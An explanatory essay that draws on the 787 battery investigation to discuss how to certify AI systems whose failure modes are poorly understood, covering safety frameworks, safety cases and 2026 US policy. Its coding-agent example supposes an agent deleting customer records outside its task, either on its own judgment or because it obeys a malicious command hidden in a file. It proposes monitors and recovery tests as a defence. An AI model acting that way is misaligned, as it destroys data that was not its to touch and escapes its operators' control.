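# Lessons from the Boeing 787 battery case for certifying AI systems with poorly understood failure modes

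## The 2013 battery failures, aircraft certification and AI assurance

In January 2013 the lithium-ion batteries of two Boeing 787 airliners overheated and gave off smoke within nine days of each other, and authorities in the United States, Japan and other countries grounded the 787. US regulators had certified it in August 2011, relying on a safety assessment that ruled out this kind of battery failure. The aircraft returned to service in the spring of 2013 with each battery sealed in a steel enclosure, although nobody knew why the first cell had failed.

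A failure mode is a particular way in which a component or system can fail. The 787 case is a well-documented instance of a regulator approving a new technology before anyone understood its failure modes, and people who approve advanced AI systems are now in a similar position. In aviation, a public authority makes the final decision under a formal procedure, while AI developers mostly run their own, looser process. The fullest record of the battery case is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the incident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and has no part in certifying aircraft.

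### The battery

Each 787 carries two batteries of the same model, so a weakness in the design would be present in both. The main battery sits in an equipment bay toward the front and powers selected electrical equipment. The second sits in a bay behind the main landing gear and starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that can supply electricity when the main engines are off.

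Each battery weighs about 62 pounds (28 kg) and holds eight cells in two rows of four, inside an aluminum case. The cells are connected in series, so the same current runs through all of them and their voltages, 3.7 volts each, add up to 29.6. Plastic sheets separate the cells from one another and from the case. Each cell contains three flattened rolls, each about 30 feet (9 m) long when unwound. A roll consists of a copper foil coated with carbon, an aluminum foil coated with lithium cobalt oxide, and a thin plastic separator that keeps the two foils, the electrodes, from touching. A liquid electrolyte carries charge between the electrodes and, unlike most of the battery, burns easily.

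An internal short circuit is an unwanted electrical path between the electrodes inside one cell. A stray metal particle, a wrinkle in the foil, or heat that damages the separator can create such a path. Current then flows through it and heats the cell from within.

If the cell gets hot enough, chemical reactions inside it begin to release heat, which speeds up the reactions. The result is thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature and pressure that can no longer be controlled. Tests by the NTSB and its contractor Underwriters Laboratories (UL) found that the 787's cells began to self-heat at 144°F (62°C). Earlier research cited by the NTSB found that some commercial cells took two days to reach runaway when held at their self-heating temperature, but in one abuse test, runaway came about 0.8 seconds after the first small drop in a cell's voltage. Pressure then bursts a scored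 disc in the cell wall, and the cell vents hot gas and electrolyte.

Propagation is the spread of thermal runaway from one cell to its neighbors. It is central to much of the 787 case because one venting cell makes smoke, but eight venting in succession can start a fire.

Protective circuit boards inside the case monitored the battery for overcharging, excessive discharge and overheating, and could signal the charger to stop. But they measured temperature at only two of the metal bars that link the cells, and in simulated APU starts the NTSB and UL found that a single cell could heat up quickly without the boards detecting it. Switching off the charger also does not stop a cell that is already producing its own heat.

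### Boston, Takamatsu and the grounding

On January 7, 2013, a Japan Airlines 787 landed in Boston from Tokyo at about 10:00 a.m. The airline had received the aircraft 18 days before, and it had flown for 169 hours. The crew started the auxiliary power unit (APU) while taxiing and shut down the engines at the gate. All 183 passengers and 11 crew had left by 10:20. A minute later, cleaners noticed smoke in the rear cabin. The flight recorder logged a failure of the APU battery at 10:21:15, and the APU shut down 22 seconds later. The APU had been the aircraft's only source of electricity, so the valves that should have sent the smoke overboard lost power.

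A mechanic opened the rear bay and found heavy smoke and two flames, each about three inches long, at the connector on the front of the battery case. A hand-held extinguisher did not put them out. Firefighters needed about an hour and 40 minutes to bring the fire under control, and had to cut away a metal shield to get the battery out. One firefighter suffered a minor burn.

All eight cells had gone into thermal runaway. To find where it began, investigators compared the physical damage with the electrical record. The damage was worst around cells 5 and 6. The battery's voltage had dipped, recovered once and then dropped by about as much as it would if one cell had died. UL reproduced that voltage trace by causing an internal short circuit strong enough to melt one pair of the thin aluminum strips that carry current out of a cell. The heat damage pointed to cell 6 and the voltage trace to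 cell 5, and the NTSB did not decide between them. It ruled out overcharging, an external short circuit and an outside source of heat, but could not establish what had caused the internal short circuit.

The second failure happened on January 16, in flight and in the other battery. An All Nippon Airways 787 flying from Yamaguchi to Tokyo had climbed past 32,000 feet when the pilots received a smoke warning. They landed at Takamatsu, where four of the 137 people aboard were slightly hurt on the evacuation slides. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that an internal short circuit had probably overheated one cell and that the heat had spread to the other cells.

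Both Japanese airlines stopped flying the 787 that day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the aircraft, then issued an emergency order that barred US operators from flying it until they had modified the battery system. Only one US airline operated the 787, with a fleet of six, but authorities in other countries took similar steps. According to Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner*, the FAA had not grounded a whole line of aircraft since 1979. The world fleet then consisted of 50 aircraft, which had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total. Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

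On April 19, 2013, the FAA approved a modified battery with more insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. Three days later it issued an order requiring the change on US aircraft before they flew again.

In its report, adopted in November 2014, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the Boston fire was an internal short circuit in one cell, which led to thermal runaway that spread to the others. It also faulted Boeing for not writing design requirements to limit the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the gap during certification. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. A Boeing spokesman told Scientific American that the company agreed with the finding on probable cause. Investigators could reach that finding without knowing what had set off the short circuit, because the design should have limited the effects of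 a short circuit whatever its cause.

### Certifying a new kind of battery

Boeing was responsible for integrating the 787's electrical equipment and getting it certified. It hired Thales, a French electronics company, to design the subsystem that included the batteries, and Thales hired GS Yuasa of Kyoto to design and build the batteries. GS Yuasa and Thales did the tests and analyses, and Boeing reviewed them. The FAA then judged whether the results met its rules, in part through Boeing engineers it had authorized to act on its behalf. Such delegates can accept particular tests and reports, but only the FAA can issue the certificate.

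That certificate results from type certification, the regulator's finding that an aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules. Every aircraft of the type must then conform to that design. Boeing applied for the 787's certificate in March 2003 and received it more than eight years later.

Aircraft certification rules are written for familiar technology. In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, and the FAA concluded that its existing battery rules did not adequately cover them. For novel features like this, US law provides for special conditions, which are extra requirements that the FAA writes with the applicant's participation. The FAA issued nine for the 787's batteries, and they took effect in November 2007.

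A requirement also needs a method of compliance, the agreed test or analysis by which an applicant shows that a design meets the requirement. Boeing listed its methods in a certification plan. The FAA first approved the plan in December 2005, and Boeing had to keep it up to date as the work went on.

For systems critical to flight, a principal method is the safety assessment, in which the applicant analyzes what can fail, how badly, how often and what limits the harm. Boeing's assessment, dated September 2009, combined several techniques. A functional hazard assessment starts from what a system is for and ranks the consequences if it stops working or works wrongly. A failure modes and effects analysis works up from the parts, examining how each might fail and how that would affect the aircraft. A fault tree works down from a feared outcome to the combinations of faults that could produce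 it.

The severity ranking determines how rare a failure has to be. A catastrophic failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, so its average probability must be below 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. A hazardous failure would greatly reduce the aircraft's safety margins or capabilities and seriously injure or kill a small number of people. Its limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

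Boeing classified battery venting with fire as catastrophic and venting or smoke without fire as hazardous. It knew that internal short circuits could happen, but counted them among the causes of venting without fire because it assumed that only the affected cell would vent. The safety assessment did not analyze the possibility that a short circuit could spread through the battery and set it on fire, which belonged in the catastrophic class.

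### How developers approve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Nobody issues anything like a type certificate for one. Its developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or helps a user who asks for instructions to make a weapon. It then adds safeguards, which are measures within or around the system meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter on requests, a monitor of the model's actions or a limit on who gets access. The developer decides for itself whether the result is good enough, releases the model and publishes a report on what it tested.

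Most leading developers commit themselves in advance through a safety framework. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a company-wide policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and sets out what the company will do when a model crosses one. The closest equivalent in the 787 program is the certification plan, but there is a large difference in that Boeing needed the FAA to agree to its plan.

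Laws have begun to require parts of this practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them: keep a safety framework, publish it, assess each model's risks and reduce them. California and New York, followed by Illinois, have enacted laws of this kind. Illinois requires outside audits, but California and New York leave them optional, and the text of the European Union's AI Act does not mandate outside evaluations either. An auditor's report is not a regulator's approval, and none of these laws requires a finding that a model's design is safe before its release. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills it studied in California, Illinois,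 Michigan and New York revived this requirement.

US federal review of AI models before release is voluntary. An executive order set it up on June 2, 2026, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a law firm's summary. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House was sharing the details only with companies that choose to take part. People briefed on the draft told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it provided for a 30-day government review, excluded open models (those that anyone can download) and did not clearly define which other models counted as state of the art. Five developers also have testing agreements with a Commerce Department center that CSIS called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now called the Center for Advancing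 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to an Associated Press report published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The Associated Press also reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Six companies went further on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers have since agreed to deadlines. By December 31, each is to have an internal team that monitors model safety and to have hired an outside auditor. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are due a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

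The federal government can still act against a particular model. On June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, two models developed by Anthropic. The directive restricted who could use the models, whereas an aircraft type certificate is a finding about a design. In September, the Senate was negotiating a power to block models because they are unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

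There is disagreement about whether such a power should exist. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argue that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. The 787 case gives some support to each side. The FAA had to write new requirements for an unfamiliar battery, which is slow work, and binding requirements and the regulator's review did not catch the failure that mattered.

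A developer that wanted to give an approver something like Boeing's compliance documents would probably write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. In their sketch for a current model, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows how close a safety case can come to aviation practice. The developer bears the burden of proof, and readers are meant to presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

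Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and defense, where some engineers object that a good case is hard to write and review, and that a weak one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for AI models much more advanced than those of the time, because every method of measuring or reducing the risks rested on open research questions.

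### A coding agent on live servers

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work on the live servers its customers use. A coding agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it read files, write programs and run commands. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as examples.

The agent would install updates, clear full disks, move databases and repair faults without a person approving each command. The company plans to give it 1 million tasks a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per task would happen about once a day.

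The company fears that the agent will destroy data outside its task. If told to delete temporary files on one server, the agent might also erase a folder containing another department's customer records. It might do so because it misread the instruction, because it understood the instruction but judged that the folder was in the way, or because it obeyed a malicious command hidden in a file. Each of these would be a different root cause, meaning the reason the failure began rather than the steps by which it spread, but the records would be lost in every case. Nobody at the company or the model's developer can say which of the three is likely, or whether there are other possible causes.

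The new laws would be little help to the person who has to approve the plan. The American ones define catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and one company's lost records would normally fall far below that. The company would have to decide based on whatever evidence the developer supplied.

The developer also could not use the simplest kind of safety case, which argues that the system could not do serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument. An agent with permission to change live servers can delete what is on them, so the case would have to show that the agent will not delete anything outside its task, or that something else will stop it or limit the loss when it does.

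## Writing requirements before the failure modes are known

By March 2006 the FAA knew that lithium-ion cells were more prone to thermal runaway than the batteries airliners already carried, but it had to write requirements with little experience of lithium-ion cells in aircraft. The nine special conditions it issued in 2007 covered much of what later went wrong in Boston, including heat from a short circuit in a single cell. The FAA still approved the battery, partly because nobody had attached a measurable limit or a thermal runaway test to the most important conditions.

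### What the FAA knew in 2006

The FAA works out special conditions in issue papers, in which its engineers review the existing rules, propose new ones and track open questions. In its March 31, 2006 paper on the 787's batteries, the FAA noted that makers of mobile phones and electric cars had already had problems with lithium-ion cells, including overcharging, excessive discharge and a liquid electrolyte that could feed a fire if the battery case broke. The FAA also wrote, as the NTSB reports, that the cells were "significantly more susceptible to internal failures" that could lead to thermal runaway than the older types, nickel-cadmium and lead-acid batteries.

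The issue paper also included Boeing's statement that its planned certification tests would show that the battery's design removed the possibility of internal short circuits, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter sent to the FAA during the Boston investigation. This claim was stronger than the assumption in Boeing's 2009 safety assessment that only the short-circuited cell would vent.

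Researchers outside aviation already knew that this assumption was risky. As early as 2000, researchers working on car batteries for US Department of Energy programs had found in tests that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could spread to other cells. They had seen this cause smoke and fire in several cell and battery designs. The FAA consulted its own specialists and a committee of RTCA, a nonprofit in which companies and regulators agree on technical standards for aviation, but it relied mainly on Boeing to decide which tests and analyses the battery needed. The NTSB thought the FAA might have seen the need for an internal short circuit test if it had consulted the researchers working on large batteries.

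Battery scientists therefore already knew about the failure mode, though it was new to airliner certification. Someone approving the coding agent could make the same mistake by asking only its developer how it might fail. Companies that already let such agents work on their servers may have lost data in ways the developer has never seen.

### Four of the nine conditions

The FAA wanted the special conditions to make lithium-ion batteries as safe as older types were under its existing rules. Conditions 1, 2, 6 and 7 dealt with overheating. The others covered toxic or explosive gases, flammable and corrosive fluids, low charge and maintenance.

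Condition 1 required safe cell temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging. The same applied after a failure of the charging or monitoring system, unless the applicant had shown that such a failure was extremely remote, which in aviation means rarer than about 1 in 10 million flight hours. The FAA did not specify a safe temperature, and aviation standards gave no method for determining one, although a test manual for electric and hybrid cars did. The condition also mentioned only failures of the charging or monitoring system, so it did not clearly cover a cell that failed by itself while both systems were working normally.

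Condition 2 was much broader. The battery's design had to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", which describes thermal runaway. The condition made no exception for rare failures, so read literally, a single runaway from any cause would breach it. Boeing and the FAA read it more narrowly. Their representatives testified at an NTSB hearing in April 2013 that they had considered only failures that led to both smoke and fire. They had also believed that only overcharging a cell or battery could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. On that reading, Boeing could meet the condition by preventing overcharging. The certification plan the FAA approved in January 2007, more than eight months before it issued the final conditions, contained no internal short circuit test.

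The absolute wording of condition 2 may have encouraged the narrow reading. No manufacturer can prove that a lithium-ion cell will never short-circuit internally, so Boeing and the FAA needed an interpretation that a real battery could satisfy. They found one by limiting the causes they would consider, but that limit does not appear in the condition's text.

Condition 6 came closest to the Boston failure. It required each installation to prevent hazardous effects on the aircraft's structure or essential systems from the most heat the battery could produce during a short circuit of the whole battery or an individual cell. The condition thus started from a short circuit and dealt with its effects. But the amount of heat depends on how many cells go into runaway. An applicant who assumes that only one cell will vent has to protect the aircraft from only that cell's heat, whereas eight cells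 went into runaway in Boston. Investigators found electrolyte residue and heat damage about 20 inches (51 cm) from the battery. The heat had damaged an equipment rack and a floor panel, but none of the structure that carries flight loads. Because the FAA had specified neither an amount of heat nor a test to produce it, how demanding condition 6 was depended on the applicant's assumption about whether runaway would spread between cells.

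Condition 7 required automatic control of the charging rate and a system that would detect overheating or battery failure, give a warning and disconnect the charger. It was the easiest of the four conditions to check, because an engineer can try to overcharge a battery and see whether the system intervenes. GS Yuasa also charged a battery to 36 volts for 25 hours at its maximum operating temperature, and the battery did not go into thermal runaway. Another engineer could measure each of these test conditions and the result. But overcharging did not cause the Boston fire. Condition 7 was clear because it dealt with a failure mode engineers already understood.

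Boeing could have filled the gap in the battery specification it gave its suppliers, but that specification had no requirements for how the battery should perform once a cell was in thermal runaway. GS Yuasa had put space and insulation between the cells to stop a runaway from spreading. However, Boeing had not fully tied these features to measurable performance, and the NTSB found that the qualification tests never verified that they worked. No certification document linked each special condition to the tests meant to satisfy it.

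The FAA applied the same special conditions to lithium-ion batteries in versions of the Boeing 777 and 737 and in the Airbus A380, but it agreed on the methods of compliance with each applicant separately. Two manufacturers could therefore use different tests to meet the same conditions.

### A temperature limit from an older battery

Boeing set one measurable limit, a maximum battery operating temperature of 158°F (70°C), the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in other aircraft. The NTSB considered this too high for the new cells because UL had found that they began to heat themselves at 144°F (62°C). If UL was right, the cells could already be moving toward thermal runaway while the battery was within its permitted temperature range.

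GS Yuasa had looked for a safe temperature by heating cells until they vented, then holding others at lower temperatures for various lengths of time and seeing no venting. The NTSB objected that these cells might not have stayed hot long enough. UL instead used accelerating rate calorimetry, in which technicians slowly warm a cell while preventing heat from escaping, and look for the temperature at which the cell starts to heat itself.

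The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, disputed UL's result in comments that the NTSB published with its report. At the temperature UL had identified, the cell was heating itself by only about 0.01°C per minute, below the instrument's sensitivity threshold of 0.02°C per minute, so the BEA argued that the reading was not meaningful. A fully charged cell did not reach the threshold until 185°F (85°C). That would put the start of self-heating 27°F above Boeing's limit, whereas UL's figure put it 14°F below. The BEA had raised the same point in joint comments with Thales, which had designed the subsystem containing the battery and so had an interest in the answer.

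The objection seriously weakens the 144°F figure, but it does not show that the cells were stable at that temperature, only that UL could not tell with its instrument. If the reading of 0.01°C per minute was real, a cell that lost no heat would warm by about 14°C (26°F) in a day, and the warming would speed up as the cell grew hotter. In an aircraft some of the heat would escape, but UL noted that the reactions can sustain themselves unless the heat dissipates safely. In one of GS Yuasa's tests, a battery stored at 185°F for 18 hours did not go into runaway, which supports the BEA. But some of the commercial cells in earlier research had taken two days to go into runaway.

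The dispute has little bearing on what started the Boston fire, because the equipment bays are usually only 50 to 59°F in flight. It matters because the battery's makers had not based the 158°F limit on the temperature at which the new cells began to heat themselves, so even if the limit was safe, nobody knew how much margin it left. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop a method for finding this self-heating temperature in future designs.

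The coding agent could inherit a limit in the same way. Suppose the company lets its human administrators delete up to 1,000 files in a single task without a second person's approval. That may be reasonable for people, who do a few tasks a day and may notice when something looks wrong. If the company applies the same rule to the agent's 1 million daily tasks, the agent could delete 1 billion files a day without breaking it. The rule would be precise and easy to check but would give almost no protection.

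### Assuming that a cell has already failed

In May 2014 the NTSB asked the FAA for a requirement that did not depend on knowing why a cell might fail. Recommendation A-14-32 called for tests that force one cell of a permanently installed battery into thermal runaway. The manufacturer would have to show that the installation limited the harm from any spread to other cells and from any electrolyte, fire or debris that escaped the battery case. The tests would have to reproduce the installation on the aircraft, under the conditions that led to the worst outcome. A companion recommendation asked the FAA to require such tests for new aircraft designs with these batteries.

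The test starts from thermal runaway, which can result from a metal particle, a wrinkle in the foil or a cause nobody has thought of. An applicant could no longer leave out internal short circuits by arguing that only overcharging was dangerous. According to the NTSB, Boeing's description of its 2013 tests of the redesigned 787 battery was already consistent with the recommendation.

The worst conditions are hard to identify, however. The NTSB's tests suggested that the battery's temperature and its electrical connection to the aircraft could both change the result. How testers start the runaway also matters. In March 2014 the NTSB and UL tried three methods on single 787 cells: denting the cell, driving a nail into it and heating it with a hot pad. The peak temperature at the same point on the cell's case ranged from about 464°F to 707°F (240°C to 375°C), and the hot pad produced the highest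 peaks. If a requirement does not specify the method, an applicant can choose the mildest one. The NTSB therefore also asked the FAA to work with battery experts on guidance for starting a runaway realistically.

Japan's investigators made similar requests. *The response from the FAA to the safety recommendation* (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2014) includes recommendations that the FAA check whether its battery standards reproduce an aircraft's electrical environment and tell manufacturers to test equipment as it would operate in flight.

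The FAA replied to the NTSB in August 2014 that it was working with RTCA to revise DO-311, the 2008 standard for rechargeable lithium batteries in aircraft. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa had all belonged to the committee that wrote the original. The NTSB welcomed the revision but worried that a standard for the battery alone might miss problems that arise from its installation.

The FAA's *Guidance on Testing and Installation of Rechargeable Lithium Battery and Battery Systems* (October 2015) connected the special conditions to particular tests. It lists a thermal runaway containment test among the ways to comply with conditions 2 and 6. For large batteries, it took this test from DO-347, a standard for small and medium batteries. Applicants do not have to follow the guidance, but the FAA accepts the method of those who do.

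The guidance also changed the practical meaning of condition 2. The original wording, which the FAA kept, says that the design must prevent thermal runaway. According to the guidance, the intent is to "minimize the impact" of a runaway caused by any failure within the battery, and the probability of that impact must be no more than 1 in 1 billion flight hours. A manufacturer can work toward this without claiming that cells never fail. The phrase "any failure" also rules out the reading that Boeing and the FAA had used for the 787. But a battery designer who read only the condition would not know that its purpose was to limit the effects of a runaway.

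RTCA approved the revised standard, DO-311A, on December 19, 2017, according to the FAA presentation *Lithium Battery Systems for Aerospace Applications* (Pereira, 2023). The FAA adopted it three months later through a technical standard order, which sets a minimum performance standard for a piece of equipment. The aviation news outlet The Air Current describes the revision as a consequence of the 787 grounding.

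The special conditions changed less. The sixth condition in the FAA's standard wording, in *14 CFR, Part 25 Special conditions* (2022), covers the maximum heat from "any failure" of the battery or its cells, while the 787's version covered only short circuits. The conditions still contain no numbers, which can work if they state the outcome and a standard supplies the test. In 2007 the FAA had stated the outcome but had no standard that supplied the test.

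Writing the test is still difficult. RTCA's *SC235 Plenary 34 Meeting Summary* (2024) includes comments on a draft standard for non-rechargeable lithium batteries. If thermal runaway involved several cells, the draft required a written analysis of the battery's design and the test results. A reviewer called this requirement vague, and any manufacturer could meet it by writing the analysis.

Regulators have gone further for the much larger batteries that drive electric aircraft. The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team's *Thermal runaway for propulsion battery* (2024) sets out a joint position of the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The two agencies warn that the technical standard order based on DO-311A is not sufficient for these batteries, although some companies had assumed it was. They treat thermal runaway as likely, and as catastrophic unless the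 aircraft can still fly and land safely.

The two agencies ask for three tests at the most adverse operating temperature. Testers first force a single cell into runaway to see whether the runaway spreads. They then force into runaway the smallest number of cells that will make it spread slowly. Finally, they aim to force at least 20% of the cells into runaway within about a minute, to find out whether the container can withstand the worst temperature and pressure. Computer models may help identify the most dangerous cases, but the manufacturer must demonstrate containment in a full-scale test. If the testers cannot get a runaway to spread, the manufacturer does not automatically pass and must discuss with the regulator whether the test was suitable.

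The agencies disagree about how strict the single-cell test should be. EASA wants manufacturers to prevent any spread from one cell to another or add further protection. The FAA thinks this rule is hard to enforce because the result depends so much on the battery's design and on how testers carry out the test. Industry has also looked for alternatives to the DO-311A tests. SAE's *ARP7131 Verification Process for Thermal Runaway Mitigation in Large Electrical Energy Storage* (2024) describes a way to determine the worst credible runaway for large propulsion batteries, so that manufacturers need not test a whole battery with its protections switched off. More than a decade after the Boston fire, there is broad agreement on assuming the failure, but engineers still disagree about how severe a failure to assume.

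### Choosing a kind of requirement for AI

Whoever approves an AI system can write requirements about how developers work, what a model is able to do, what outcomes the system must avoid, or how the system must behave after an assumed failure. Most existing AI rules concern how developers work. This is true of all the duties that the think tank CSIS found in American, European and voluntary rules, such as keeping a safety framework and assessing each model's risks.

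Aviation's work on machine learning also concentrates on process. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, control the quality of its training data and verify how well it performs on data it has not seen. The paper covers systems that assist or work with a person, but not those that act more independently, as the coding agent would. EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have worked on a joint standard for aviation products that contain AI (ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe), which they describe as a process standard.

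Regulators can write process requirements before they know how a system fails, and these can catch careless work. But a developer can follow every step and still build a system with a dangerous flaw. The ANAC-EASA-FAA-TCCA Certification Management Team states that, for batteries, a disciplined development process does not replace evaluating containment. Under a similar rule for AI, a well-kept safety framework could not make up for a missing test.

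Capability thresholds are more specific. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and lists four risks that developers who follow the code must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers choose their own risk levels, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since August 2026.

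Anthropic's framework has a lower threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons that are not novel, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In November 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Its September 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, had already treated that model as reaching the lower one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

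A threshold is useful when harm depends on a rare skill that testers can measure. It would not help much with the coding agent, because deleting a folder of customer records takes no unusual skill, only permission and a reason. A model could be below every threshold on a developer's list and still destroy the records, just as a 787 battery with excellent protection against overcharging could still catch fire.

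The company could cover that case with an outcome requirement that the agent never destroy data outside its task. Like condition 2, this covers the right harm, whatever the cause. It also has the same weakness, because the developer cannot prove that the agent will never do it. The developer and the company might then agree to read the requirement more narrowly, for example as covering only data loss caused by malicious instructions, and test for nothing else.

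Requirements that assume a failure avoid this problem, as long as the approver can name the harm. They do not help with harms nobody has imagined, and they are less useful where the damage is immediate and permanent. For the coding agent, the best choice is probably to keep the outcome as the goal and test against an assumed failure. Process requirements and capability thresholds can add protection, but meeting them would not show whether the company could recover its records.

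### Two requirements that an approver could test

Condition 2 could have read as follows:

> The test must use a fully charged battery, installed as it will be on the aircraft and brought to the permitted temperature that gives the worst result. When one cell is forced into thermal runaway, the runaway must not spread to any other cell. The test must then be repeated with more cells at once until the runaway does spread. Even then, no flame, electrolyte or debris may leave the battery's housing, no smoke may reach the people on board, and every system needed for a safe landing must keep working.

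The applicant would have to try several ways of starting the runaway and use the most severe realistic one. It would also have to repeat the test on several batteries and start from different cells, and the regulator would set the number of each in advance. The ban on spread to a second cell follows EASA's approach. The other requirements would apply even if the first test went well, so an applicant could not pass with one lucky result, such as the absence of spread in GS Yuasa's 2006 nail test.

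The requirement includes a clause about systems needed for landing because a battery that fails safely may still stop supplying power. In the Takamatsu incident, a switch that connects the battery to the aircraft opened unexpectedly, very probably because cells had vented. The Japan Transport Safety Board therefore asked the FAA to assess how this could affect a flight, and thought the risk of losing all electric power might need to be reconsidered. A requirement that dealt only with heat and smoke would not cover this loss of power.

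The same approach gives a requirement for the coding agent. The time limits in it are only illustrations:

> Assume the agent has already tried to delete or alter as much data outside its task as its permissions allow. The company's systems must cut off its access within one minute of the first harmful command, without relying on the agent's cooperation. Within four hours, the company must restore every affected record to the state it was in no more than five minutes before that command. The agent must have no way to change or delete the backups.

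This requirement applies no matter why the agent destroyed the data, so the company can run the test without first finding the root cause.

To run the test, the company would build a copy of its live servers with the same permissions, network connections and backup system. Testers would then try several ways of causing damage, as the NTSB and UL did with battery cells. They could run a simple program that deletes everything it can reach, tell the agent to cause as much damage as possible, and let a skilled engineer use the agent's account. The most damaging attempt would decide the result. The simple program alone might be too mild a test, because it would not look for weaknesses in the backup system.

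The testers should also try slow damage. An agent that altered a few records a day might go unnoticed for weeks. If the company kept backups for 30 days and discovered the problem on day 40, it might have no clean copy of the first records the agent altered. To meet the one-minute limit, the company would need a monitor that checks each change against the agent's assigned task, which would be much harder to build than an alarm for mass deletion.

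Recovery also disrupts legitimate work. At 1 million tasks a day, the agent completes about 3,500 tasks in five minutes. Restoring whole servers to an earlier state would undo the legitimate work from that period along with the damage, so the company would have to decide in advance how much work it was willing to repeat. Cutting off the agent would also stop every other task it was doing, including urgent repairs.

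The requirement covers only the destruction of data. If the agent sent customer records to a stranger, restoring the servers would not undo the leak. The company would need a separate requirement to prevent such leaks, for instance by giving the agent no connection to outside networks.

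## Finding, recording and checking the assumptions

Boeing assumed that a short-circuited cell would vent alone, but did not state or justify this assumption in its safety assessment. The assumption determined which failures the engineers treated as catastrophic, which protections they built and which tests they proposed to the FAA. Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's engineers read the assessment without noticing the problem.

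### How a test result became an unstated assumption

According to the NTSB, Boeing recognized that a short circuit in one cell might spread through the battery, and it assessed that risk using a single development test that GS Yuasa had run in November 2006. In the test, the neighboring cells grew hotter but did not vent. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would heat the surface of one cell and release some smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation system could clear.

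The engineers used this conclusion in the hazard analysis, where they had to list what could cause each type of venting. They listed overcharging as the only cause of venting with fire. They listed internal short circuits as a cause of venting without fire, along with external short circuits, outside heat, charging too fast, charging in the cold and recharging a battery that had run too low.

Boeing then built its strongest protection against overcharging, the only cause it had listed for a battery fire. It required the probability of an overcharge to be no more than 1 in 1 billion flight hours and the monitoring and protection circuits to let no overcharge go undetected. For smoke and gas, it accepted the looser limit for hazardous failures. Its failure modes and effects analysis found no single battery failure that would be catastrophic. An internal short circuit is a single failure, but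 the engineers had already decided that its effects were less than catastrophic.

A rough calculation shows how much depended on that decision. Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. If a venting cell could set the whole battery on fire, then even if the prediction was right, Boeing would have had to show that fewer than 1 in 100 ventings did so. A single test in which the runaway did not spread is not enough to show a rate that low.

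Boeing's conclusion about smoke had a similar weakness because it relied on a ventilation system that needed electricity. In Boston, the system lost power when the auxiliary power unit shut down at the gate. With the engines running, the aircraft would have had other power, so the assumption about ventilation may have been reasonable in flight but wrong on the ground. Nobody could check this unless someone wrote down the assumption and its conditions.

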